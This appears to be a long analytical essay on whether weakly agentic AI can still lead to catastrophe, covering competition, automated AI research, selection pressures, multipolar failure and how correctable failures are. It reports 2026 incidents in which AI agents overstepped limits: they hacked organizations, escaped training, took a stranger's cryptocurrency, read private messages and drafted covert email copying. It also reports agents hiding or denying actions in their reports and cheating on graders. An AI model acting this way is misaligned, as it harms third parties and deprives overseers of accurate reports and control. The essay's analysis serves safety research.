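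These are good arguments that people will let AI act without asking first, but weaker arguments that they will build strongly goal-directed AI. A trading program buys and sells all day without approval, but its owners strictly limit what it can do, and it doesn't look for other ways to profit, such as lobbying the regulator. People do want their goals achieved, but that only requires the person and the AI to pursue them together. A manager could decide each morning what the system should work on, and the system could plan no further than that evening. The long-term goal would then stay with the manager, though this would not make the system safe, as the example of the power company's one-day agent showed.

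Grace notes that even a weakly agentic system spares its buyer some of the work of deciding what to do. Strongly agentic AI would still have an advantage in work where a human manager's daily decisions would be too slow or too poor, such as running a large company or, in Carlsmith's example, a military campaign. Few buyers want AI for such work, but they have a great deal of money.

### Agency as a by-product of training

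Branwen's second argument is that agents learn better. AlphaGo first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves of human players. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions that had never come up in human games. Similarly, a robot arm would learn little about gripping from recordings of random movements, because almost none would end in a grip. It has to try a movement, see what happens and try a better one. A developer who only wanted a more accurate system might therefore end up training an agent.

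*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that developers can't prevent this just by wanting a docile tool. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test.

Branwen uses "action" very broadly, to include a network's choice of which part of a picture to examine, which example to train on next and what learning rate to use. These choices improve performance, but none of them gives a system goals involving anything outside the computation. AlphaGo, for example, still only played Go after extensive training.

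Training time is another obstacle. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a whole task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Training an AI this way to run a company for ten years would require many ten-year runs. Shorter runs should produce shorter-term goals, unless what the model learns carries over to longer tasks.

Training can produce more agency than developers intended, at least over short periods. OpenAI trained its models to finish tasks and to delegate, and in July 2026 this led to projects that lasted for days and served other agents' tasks. Nobody has yet shown that training produces a model that pursues one outcome for months, but developers keep training on longer tasks because customers pay for them.

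### Competition that punishes restraint

Some developers may prefer not to build strong agents, but they may not hold out, mainly because of competition. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe companies racing to release systems before testing them adequately, and failing to coordinate even when everyone agrees about the problem. If four companies hold back and a fifth doesn't, the fifth gets the customers. Anthropic similarly argues that a single company pausing development would only change who leads.

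Military competition may be harder to resist. Branwen describes how the US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, while officials promised to keep a human in charge of every decision. He accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

Accidents also hurt companies competitively, which gives them a reason to avoid agents they can't control. In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown, and OpenAI had already paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. President Trump rejected new rules, so this restraint was voluntary.

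Avoiding strongly agentic AI puts a company at a competitive disadvantage only if strong agents are more profitable than weak ones. If a weakly agentic system did the work almost as well, the company would give up very little. An agreement to avoid strong agents would also be easier to reach while only a few companies can afford to train leading models. Cheaper research would increase the number of companies that have to agree.

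### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic tried to answer this question for its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. It used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

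Anthropic estimated these shares from Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. The index also measures shares of work, not speed. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects that such measures ignore how AI changes the work a company does. If researchers have Claude run a hundred small experiments they would otherwise have skipped, the share of AI-led work rises even if the important projects move no faster.

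OpenAI instead uses a milestone, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled person a few days. In September it announced that it had built one. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and people still choose what to study. The claim also seems at odds with the company's other figures, which show its agents completing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own.

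In April 2026, Anthropic staff reported in surveys that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a response to an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR warns that its own research shows how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

Even an accurate figure would be hard to interpret, because estimates differ on how large a gain would double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough. If that guess is right, a true fourfold gain would already bring progress close to doubling, and the post treats the survey figure with suspicion.

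*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), by the outside evaluator METR, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public can therefore inspect only the weaker evidence, and the people who have seen all of it remain uncertain.

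AI is better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models reproduced about 20 percent of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later. But in METR's tests, models did not design any AI evaluations that METR's staff considered useful. Many of the agents doing this work are already agentic in some respects but not others.

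### Would faster research feed on itself?

If better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, the weakly agentic stage could be short. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this loop would sustain an acceleration by itself, without more researchers or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

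Here *r* is how much the efficiency of training methods grows for each unit of growth in research effort, *e* is how much a gain in AI capability adds to research effort, and *c* is how much a gain in efficiency adds to capability. If their product is above 1, each improvement makes the next proportional improvement come faster. If it is below 1, growth that depends on the loop alone fades.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. They set *r* at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate *c* at 6.5, so *e* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one extra point on the index, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

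To estimate how much each point has added to productivity, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when studies disagreed about whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI has made researchers four times as productive since then, each point added about 9 percent (ln 4 / 16). Even with that fourfold figure, which is probably too high, the gain per point is below the threshold.

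The result is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that rate and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. But if AI has only doubled productivity, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, each point added about 4 percent, and the condition fails at either growth rate. The 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the current value is higher and rising.

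The loop can also stall. Suppose training a model costs 100 units, split evenly between two processes, and AI improves only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a hundred times cheaper, the total falls only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, with AI helping most where people can easily check the results. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly describes how the gains from AI's help have to outpace the growing difficulty of the remaining research.

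The successor argument doesn't depend on self-sustaining acceleration, because ordinary steady progress could also lead to strong agents. Acceleration would mainly affect how much warning people had.

### Could weakly agentic AI make its successors safe?

Karnofsky hoped that a tool-like AI would help work out how to make AI safe, perhaps so effectively that earlier theories on the subject wouldn't matter. This is the best reason to welcome a weakly agentic stage. A strongly agentic research assistant might have a reason to pass its own goals on to its successors, but one like Bengio's Scientist AI would not. The advantage disappears if the assistant only looks weakly agentic and, like the model Evans described, tries to sabotage safety research.

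If weakly agentic AI speeds up safety and capability research equally, it does not increase the amount of safety research done before strong agents arrive. Suppose strong agents are 100 months of capability research away, and companies do one month of safety research for every ten months of capability research. They will have done ten months of safety research when strong agents arrive. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, strong agents will arrive in 20 months, and companies will still have done the equivalent of ten months of safety research at the original pace. A weakly agentic stage helps if safety research speeds up more than capability research, or if developers choose to spend a larger share of their effort on safety.

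There is a small sign of the latter. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research computing power for safety work, but safety's share was about 12 percent for research done by AI, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. The figures cover one week at one company, and computing power is a poor measure of safety research that depends mostly on people thinking.

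Differences in how easily people can check results probably matter more. An engineer can find out in an afternoon whether a new method makes training cheaper, but no quick test shows whether a model will stay honest once it has real power. If AI helps most with work that is easy to check, as Cunningham and colleagues expect, it will tend to speed up capability research more than the hardest parts of safety research. It should still help with the easier parts, such as building monitors and finding ways models cheat.

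*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Karnofsky's. It argues that capable tools may be harmless alone, but the first strong agents could use them immediately and would be more dangerous the longer the tools had been improving. The post suggests speeding up research on agents and slowing down the tools. That advice makes sense only if strong agents will be built anyway and the tools would contribute little to safety in the meantime. Developers have been turning their models into agents soon after training them, so less unused capability accumulates.

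### What would keep AI weakly agentic?

For the weakly agentic stage to last, weakly agentic systems would have to do most of what buyers want, including long projects, so that stronger agents would add little profit. Training for those projects would have to leave the systems' goals short-lived, or developers would need a reliable way to detect when training had produced longer-lasting goals. Everyone with the means to build strong agents would also have to choose not to or be prevented from doing so.

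In 2022, Grace described what the world might look like if such conditions held. Customers would mostly want systems that transform inputs in a known way. Companies that set out to build non-agentic AI would easily succeed, and training would never produce an agent unexpectedly. Part of this description is already false in 2026. AI companies openly sell agents, and the July incident shows that training can produce unintended persistence.

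The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a middle possibility in which AI makes a company of 100 people as productive as one of 10,000 or more, while people still decide the direction. Anthropic thinks it is on this path. This stage could last a long time if managers kept making the important decisions even when AI could make them better and faster, but that would put their companies at a competitive disadvantage.

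Outside forces may slow the development of strongly agentic AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. But a shortage of computing power slows every kind of AI, including AI that would help with safety. A law specifically against strong agents would need a test that distinguishes them from patchily agentic systems, and no such test exists.

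The weakly agentic stage would only have to last until people knew how to build strong agents safely or had a dependable way to prevent them, but even that could be difficult. If there were a 5 percent chance each year that somebody built a strongly agentic system, the chance of getting through 20 years without one would be about 36 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would be about 82 percent.

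## Can training, companies and markets do the optimizing instead?

A process can push steadily toward one outcome without anyone building a strongly goal-directed system. It can produce many versions of a system, measure them, keep the ones that score best and start again from those. After enough rounds, the surviving versions will be very good at getting a high score, even if none of them contains anything like a goal. Breeders gave dachshunds short legs this way so that the dogs could follow badgers underground, and the dogs didn't need to want short legs for this to work.

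### How a recommender drifts

Suppose a video app chooses what to show with a program that has one setting, the share of alarming videos in each person's feed. The setting starts at 10 percent. Every month, engineers try three versions on different groups of users: one with the current share, one with five points more and one with five points less. They keep the version whose users watch longest. In this invented case, people watch for

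40 + 0.4*s* − 0.004*s*<sup>2</sup>

minutes a day when *s* percent of the videos are alarming. The first test gives 41.9 minutes at 5 percent, 43.6 at 10 and 45.1 at 15, so the engineers adopt 15 percent. The next month they adopt 20. The drift ends at 50 percent, because 45 and 55 both do slightly worse. Suppose also that someone asks users whether they spent the time well, but the engineers never look at the answers.

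| Month | Alarming videos | Minutes a day | Users who say they spent the time well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 43.6 | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 46.4 | 78% |
| 4 | 30% | 48.4 | 72% |
| 6 | 40% | 49.6 | 62% |
| 8 | 50% | 50.0 | 48% |

No part of the system is trying to alarm anyone. The program fills a quota, and the engineers don't need to know what the setting controls, since they only compare minutes. The rule about which version to keep determines which way the setting moves. If the engineers kept the version that users rated best, the same monthly tests would bring the setting back to 10 percent.

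The last two months of drift add 24 seconds of viewing a day and lower satisfaction by 14 points. Near the top of the curve, further drift adds almost no viewing time, but the harm still grows quickly. A company that stopped at 30 percent would keep 97 percent of the viewing time and most of the goodwill.

This process searches much less effectively than a planner. It only tries settings next to the current one, and it would never produce a plan to lobby against a rival app. Real recommenders have millions of adjustable numbers, so selection can find combinations that no engineer would have thought of, but these are still limited to what the program can do. Selection therefore becomes more dangerous when the systems it works on can do more.

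### Training as selection

Training a language model is a selection process of this kind that adjusts billions of settings. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), uses it to explain the summer's incidents. A model first learns to imitate human writing. Developers then train it by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, tasks that require tools, and conversations scored for good behavior by human raters or by AI systems that predict the raters' judgments. In each case, training makes well-scored behavior more likely. The rewards do nothing else, and they stop when training ends, but the model keeps behaving as if they were still coming.

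When Bengio writes that such systems "seek" and "try", he means it in the sense that a plant seeks sunlight, and his argument doesn't depend on consciousness. Flattery is his simplest case. Raters often prefer text that agrees with them to text that is true, so training produces models that agree with people. Self-preservation, as when a model resists being replaced, is more complicated. Bengio suggests that it comes partly from instrumental convergence and partly from imitating human writing, which is full of people trying to survive and control their circumstances.

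Bengio's explanation of cheating starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people make it a target. Developers can state some goals exactly, such as winning a hacking contest, but they can describe good conduct only in general terms. According to TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), Bengio thinks a capable agent may resolve a conflict between the two by interpreting the vague rule in a way that lets it win, much as people talk themselves into believing that what they want is allowed. Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)* adds that the goal of capturing the flag stays the same each time a model goes over the problem, while what counts as cheating remains open to argument.

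Coordination could arise in the same way. If developers reward a group of agents for a shared result, an agent that gives up its own reward to help the others will sometimes score better in training. Companies don't publish enough detail to show how much they train agents this way. Bengio presents all of these explanations as hypotheses. The explanation of flattery is the most secure, because it assumes only that raters like agreement.

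### Being selected for reward and wanting it

Two models can flatter equally well for different reasons. One has a habit of agreeing that training strengthened. The other has learned that approval raises its score, and it works out how to get approval. Training alone wouldn't separate them, but a change in the situation might. If we tell both models that today's raters will mark flattery down, the first will keep flattering and the second will stop. Only the second has a reason to look for unfamiliar ways to raise its score, such as editing the file that records it.

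In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) warn that a model could also learn goals of its own, keep pursuing them in situations unlike its training and seek power to achieve them. We can know that selection produced a behavior without knowing whether the model has such goals.

Bengio advises anyone who wants to anticipate more capable agents to ask what a rational goal-seeker would do. This is good advice for a model that pursues a high score, but it would overestimate a model that has only habits and would keep following them after they stopped working. The agents that attacked Hugging Face invented ways of getting information about their grader, so they look more like the model that pursues a score. Training therefore seems to have done more than select habits in the most capable agents of 2026, and the idea of optimization without any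 internal goal fits simpler systems such as recommenders better.

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objects to this way of talking altogether. In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, she argues that software has no purposes apart from the specifications, incentives and tests its developers chose, so deceptive behavior is evidence about their safety work. She wants testing obligations, incident reporting and liability for foreseeable harm. Bengio also holds developers accountable, and the selection account supports Dignum on responsibility, since somebody decided what to reward. But developers can be responsible for behavior they never intended, as the app's engineers were for the alarm that resulted from their choice to count minutes.

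### Companies that set only the target

Companies select again after training by keeping whichever combination of model, instructions and tools brings in the most money, and competitors copy what works. An owner can therefore set a target and leave the method to trial and error.

People seem more willing to cheat through a machine when they don't have to tell it exactly what to do. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to instruct machines to carry out tasks in which cheating paid. Requests for cheating increased when people could choose training examples or set a broad goal instead of giving exact instructions. Similarly, a manager who would never write "lie to the customer" might be comfortable setting a sales target that leads employees to lie.

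AI agents may also learn to be dishonest by competing. Clubic's *Les agents IA chinois adoptent déjà les mauvaises habitudes des agents américains*, which relays a Reuters review of recent research, describes a simulation in which agents built on the Chinese models Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi bid for business contracts. Between 84 and 88 percent of sessions contained at least one false statement. When the agents could learn from their earlier exchanges and try again, the rate of lying rose from 12 to 20 percent. American models did little better. Lying presumably increased because false claims helped to win bids, so the rise looks like the recommender's drift. Real bidders would also face customers who remember and courts that punish fraud, so a simulation without them may exaggerate how much lying helps.

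### Going out with a whimper

*What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), is the best-known account of how such pressures could end in disaster. In the first of its two parts, machine learning makes society much better at getting what it can measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to reduce actual crime, and easier to raise people's stated satisfaction than to improve their lives. The world's direction gradually depends more on the measurable targets and less on what people want, and civilization goes out "with a whimper".

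In the second part, some systems develop "greedy" patterns of behavior that expand their own influence. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a pattern that increases its own power and numbers tends to spread unless people notice and remove it. Living things are good at surviving and reproducing for the same reason. Such systems would behave well as long as that was the best way to gain influence. Eventually society would depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. In a crisis, the greedy systems might gain more by taking control than by cooperating.

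Richard Ngo, first author of the paper on deep learning and alignment, questioned this last step. He argued that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a collapse, so they should police one another. Wei Dai, another reader, replied that China's military commanders once turned into warlords at around the same time, and suggested that this had not taken much coordination. Ngo's point still seems to hold while order is strong, because all the other systems would oppose one that moved early and alone.

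Ngo also disagreed with Christiano about what the first part meant. Like other readers, Ngo had counted the whimper story among the risks that don't require autonomous, generally capable AI. He removed it from one version of his survey of those risks after Christiano said he had not intended the story to be about narrow, non-agentic AI. In replies to other readers, Christiano said he expected AI systems to take control by force soon after the events of the first part, perhaps within about a year. He saw the whimper as the last period in which people could still have changed course.

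The story therefore can't serve as Christiano's argument that weakly agentic AI is enough for an existential catastrophe. Someone else might still use it to argue that, but it is much less convincing with narrow systems. If a police force's software only reduces reported crime, residents will notice the burglaries, and officials can change the target. Officials lose that ability if AI reasons better than they do about how to keep residents, journalists and officials satisfied, but a system that did this across all those situations would be much more than weakly agentic. Without such systems, the first part of the story describes a worse-run world that people could still repair.

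### When no company can afford to slow down

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI system is the cause. His "robust agent-agnostic processes" continue in much the same way whichever agents carry them out, as wars and economies do. If one general resigns or one company closes, another takes over.

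In one story, companies buy AI management assistants and gradually automate their management. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to go ahead without them. Every other board does the same, though each wishes the others would stop. The automated companies trade mainly with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Eventually they use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

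Christiano doubted that this was a new kind of failure. He argued that an AI chief executive that served its shareholders would explain the danger to the board and put as much effort into securing food and water as into building factories. If it didn't, it was misaligned in the ordinary way. Critch replied that a chief executive could follow its board's instructions faithfully and still make trade-offs that the board regretted, because the instruction was to go faster. He thought the cause was that the boards had failed to reach an agreement with each other.

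A good deal depends on how much keeping people involved slows a company's growth. Suppose half of an industry's output comes from companies whose boards review important decisions, and the other half from companies that leave everything to software. If the companies with board reviews grow by 5 percent a year and the automated ones by 10, the automated companies will account for 91 percent of output after 50 years, even though no company has changed its policy. If the reviews slow growth by only a tenth of a percentage point, so that the automated companies grow by 5.1 percent, their share will be 51 percent.

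Christiano thinks very little has to be given up to preserve human values, even over extremely long periods. Critch agrees about the long run but expects companies that ignore those values to gain a large advantage early on, while everyone is automating at once. Neither has measured the loss, which probably differs between industries. A monthly review, for example, would do far more harm to a company that trades shares than to one that builds bridges.

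The companies in Critch's story negotiate, plan and build precision factories on their own, so each company as a whole is at least moderately agentic. But none of them has to aim to control the world, or to harm anyone, for people to lose control of it.

### Small harms that add up

Some philosophers think many smaller harms could together cause a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual "decisive" picture, in which a superintelligent system causes one abrupt disaster, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative picture, smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gases, because each emission makes almost no difference but the total changes the climate.

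Her illustration is set in 2035. Fake videos are almost impossible to tell from real ones, and hackers get into people's lives through their refrigerators and mirrors. Governments watch everyone, which makes citizens censor themselves and distrust institutions, while automated trading makes markets less stable. Then a cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar argument into three claims. The first is that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment. The second is that these harms will make each other worse, so the total damage will be much greater than the sum of what each would do alone. The third is that the total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes that AI agents will not be insatiable,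 that no government or company will dominate the world and that change will be slow enough for people to deal with, at least with AI's help. His argument is therefore directly about what could go wrong if the agency premise is false.

Two harms can kill more people when they happen together than they would separately. Suppose a cyberattack that closed a city's hospitals for a week would kill 200 people, and a false rumor that drinking bleach prevents an infection would kill 20. If the rumor spread while the hospitals were closed, people who drank bleach and would have survived with treatment would die, and the total could be far more than 220.

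It is much harder to get from there to an existential catastrophe. Bales says he only wants to show that the outcome is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately leaves out ways AI might help, such as making computer systems more secure. The collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario also begins with an orchestrated attack, so somebody in it has a goal. Societies have come through blackouts, depressions and long periods of distrust, sometimes all at once. To call a collapse permanent, we need a reason why the survivors could not rebuild, and accumulated harms don't provide one unless they also destroy something needed for rebuilding. The accumulative view is more convincing as an explanation of why other dangers, such as a war or an epidemic, might do more damage than they would today.

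### Why haven't markets done this already?

A selection process often ends somewhere harmless. A baker who keeps the recipes that sell will end up with bread that people like. Television networks competed for viewers for decades, and the worst result was a lot of bad television. Even in the invented case of the video app, the drift stopped at 50 percent, which left many users irritated but caused no catastrophe.

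But where the drift stops depends on what the system can do. If the app could write a new video for each viewer every minute, the best-scoring videos might be unlike anything people have watched before, and we could learn little about their effects from the old results. Selection also doesn't account for people outside the measurement, so the app's monthly tests would miss harm to someone who never uses it but has to live with neighbors who do.

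A more general objection is that markets and states have been optimizing for centuries. Profitable companies grew and copied each other, and states that raised larger armies absorbed their neighbors. Nobody was in charge of either process, and both did enormous harm, but people still run companies and governments, and most people are much richer than their ancestors were.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues give the best reply in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because people could vote, buy or refuse to buy, and partly because none of these systems could run without people. A company needed workers and a government needed taxpayers and soldiers, so both had to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. As AI takes over the work and the decisions, people's choices will have less effect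 and the systems will need their cooperation less. A change in one system will also affect the others. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to influence the law in ways that make workers matter even less.

A dictator who replaces his soldiers with machines removes this protection on purpose. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose it through a long series of sensible decisions, even if no AI system seeks power. Governments funded by oil give some idea of the effect. They don't need to tax most of their citizens, and many political scientists think this makes them less accountable.

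This explains why the past is a poor guide, but it doesn't show how far the replacement will go or that it would be permanent. People could still own the automated companies and live on the profits, and their votes would still count in law. If the AI systems were only weakly agentic, a company's software would have no reason of its own to refuse when shareholders asked for a change. For the replacement to be permanent, either someone else would have to refuse, such as a small group of owners or officials who benefited from the arrangement, or the shareholders would have to understand so little about the company that they never asked.

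People have also changed the rules of markets before. Oil companies began selling leaded gasoline in the 1920s because adding lead was a cheap way to make engines run better, and competition kept it on sale long after doctors had warned about lead poisoning. Governments eventually banned it, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. This took about a century, but it worked because officials had to answer to people whose children were breathing the lead.

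Christiano doubts that this would work after people have handed most of the world's work to AI. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he compared this to delegating the work to 100 billion employees. People could not reverse the decision, partly because they would have no other way to get the work done, and partly because the employees would not want the change and would be powerful enough to stop it.

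Employees who don't want a change are agents with preferences, so weakly agentic AI would remove that part of the problem, but people would still depend on the AI. A country that had closed its medical schools because software made better diagnoses could not switch the software off without years of preparation, and a country that did so alone would fall behind the others. People could still make the change if enough of them agreed on it and accepted the disruption, which grows the longer they wait.

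## Are failures easier to correct when AI has no lasting goals?

People kept lead in gasoline for about a century, even though lead cannot act to prevent its removal. It was a passive hazard under Carlsmith's distinction between passive and active harm.

If AI without lasting goals is a passive hazard, people should be able to fix its failures much as they fix other faulty machinery. Whether they can matters because a disaster that people can stop and recover from is not existential.

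### Why repair should be easier

Suppose software at a port chooses which containers inspectors open, and a fault makes it wave through 2 percent of the containers it should stop. If inspectors check a random sample of 200 containers that should be stopped, they have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. Engineers can then install a corrected version, and the faulty software will not resist being replaced. The fault also stays the same when a dangerous shipment arrives, so the port can use a check in January to predict how the software will perform in June.

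None of this holds if the software has the goal of getting a particular shipment through. It could behave perfectly until that shipment arrived, so 2,000 checks before then would reveal no more than 200 checks would. It could also keep a copy of its old version and restore it after the repair.

AI systems that aren't hiding anything sometimes expose their own faults. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that a Meta employee discovered the company's AI agent, Muse, had been reading private messages on the encrypted app Signal when Muse sent a reminder to answer one. An agent that cared about keeping its access would not have sent the reminder. Meta called such cases isolated.

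People can also use AI to look for faults in AI, as long as it has no reason to hide them. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on AI to read the records, and one of the models they used had taken part in the attack. Cotra, one of the three, says they don't believe it deceived them but can't confirm this, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. If the model had no goals, they would have had to worry only about its mistakes.

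In one respect, a system that remembers little is harder to correct. NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents, found that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 unsuccessful attempts in five days to get into apps on its employees' accounts. One owner told the bot four times not to act by itself, and the next morning it tried every app it had ever been connected to. It also denied what it had done. Software that drops an instruction between sessions and keeps no record of its actions would do the same, without any defiance or intent to lie. The owner of such a system has to take away its access, because an instruction to stop won't last.

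Whatever the system is like, people can correct a failure only if

time to notice + time to repair < time until the harm is permanent

An adversarial AI makes correction slower by hiding and resisting, and it can wait to act until we have little time to prevent irreversible harm. But correction can also be slow, or the available time short, when no AI is working against us.

### Failures that last without an adversary

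Some acts do permanent harm before anyone can intervene. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* recounts one of Anthropic's tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company. It instead reached a real business with a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. A business with good backups could recover from this, but nobody can recall a released virus or a launched missile. India's central bank has proposed that financial firms be able to override or switch off any model they use, including with a kill switch. That would help stop a continuing fault, but it couldn't undo damage already done. People have to prevent irreversible acts, for example by requiring a person to approve them.

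Other failures go unnoticed because nobody is looking. The power company's altered thresholds did no visible harm for three weeks, and the agent that set them was no longer running. Much of the 2026 record consists of similar cases, in which evidence sat in a company's files for months.

People may also notice a failure and still leave the system running because they depend on it. Suppose a hospital network's dosing software has a fault that kills five patients a week, but the doctors are out of practice at calculating doses, so switching it off would kill 30 a week. If a replacement takes 20 weeks, the best choice is to leave the software on until then, even though the known fault will kill 100 patients. The slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would put whole societies in this position.

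Competition gives companies a reason to put off repairs, especially when the harm falls on someone else. If a repair costs $50 million and the fault would cost its owner $10 million and other people $500 million, an owner that considers only its own losses will not make the repair. Large enough fines or lawsuits can change this. In its November lawsuit against OpenAI over rogue agents, California asked for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. But a court could count far more violations, and the state also wants an order requiring OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance.

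The most awkward case is a repair that hides a fault without fixing it. Suppose a model cheats on 10 percent of its tasks, and an automated grader catches half of the cheating. The company measures a rate of 5 percent and trains the model until the grader catches nothing. The measured rate is now zero, but the model may still cheat on 5 percent of its tasks in ways the grader can't detect. It may even cheat more often, since training rewards undetected cheating.

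OpenAI disclosed that an internal model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Doubts about whether this was ethical appeared more than once in the model's private reasoning. The automated grader marked some of its responses correct and others incorrect, but did not consistently flag the break-in. Bengio thinks similar undetected cheating in earlier training runs may have contributed to the Hugging Face attack.

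Repairing one fault may cause another. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to someone who had no right to it. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behavior came from training models to resist prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read.

### How long companies took to notice in 2026

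The table lists some of the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, in the order they happened. In each one, a model did something its developer had not authorized.

| Event | Date | When the company knew | When it was reported | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models broke into three organizations during tests | From April | By July 30 | July 30 | Halted outside hacking tests and paused some riskier training |
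| A Google model broke into three companies during a test | May | By September | September | Confirmed the breaches |
| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | August | September 10 | Later barred live internet access in training and tests |
| An OpenAI model made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | October | Same restrictions |
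| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 21 | Tighter isolation, more monitoring and a two-week pause in some training |
| An OpenAI agent escaped during training and used an outside chatbot | September 20 | Within minutes | Late September | Paused training of its most capable models for 11 days |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19, 11 days after the agents' first message. It traced the attack to its own agents the next day and announced this on July 21, as Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026) reports.

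The quieter incidents took much longer to discover. OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn about the Medicare portal and at least nine to learn about the wallet. The model that used the wallet left the payment out of its report, according to *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026). An omission like that hides an error even if the model didn't intend to hide it.

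Nobody has shown that any of these agents had a goal that outlasted its run, so they were close to the kind of system whose failures should be easy to correct. They also left plenty of evidence. The model that used the wallet wrote about whether it had permission and decided that it could use the money because anyone might steal it, but nobody read that reasoning until months later.

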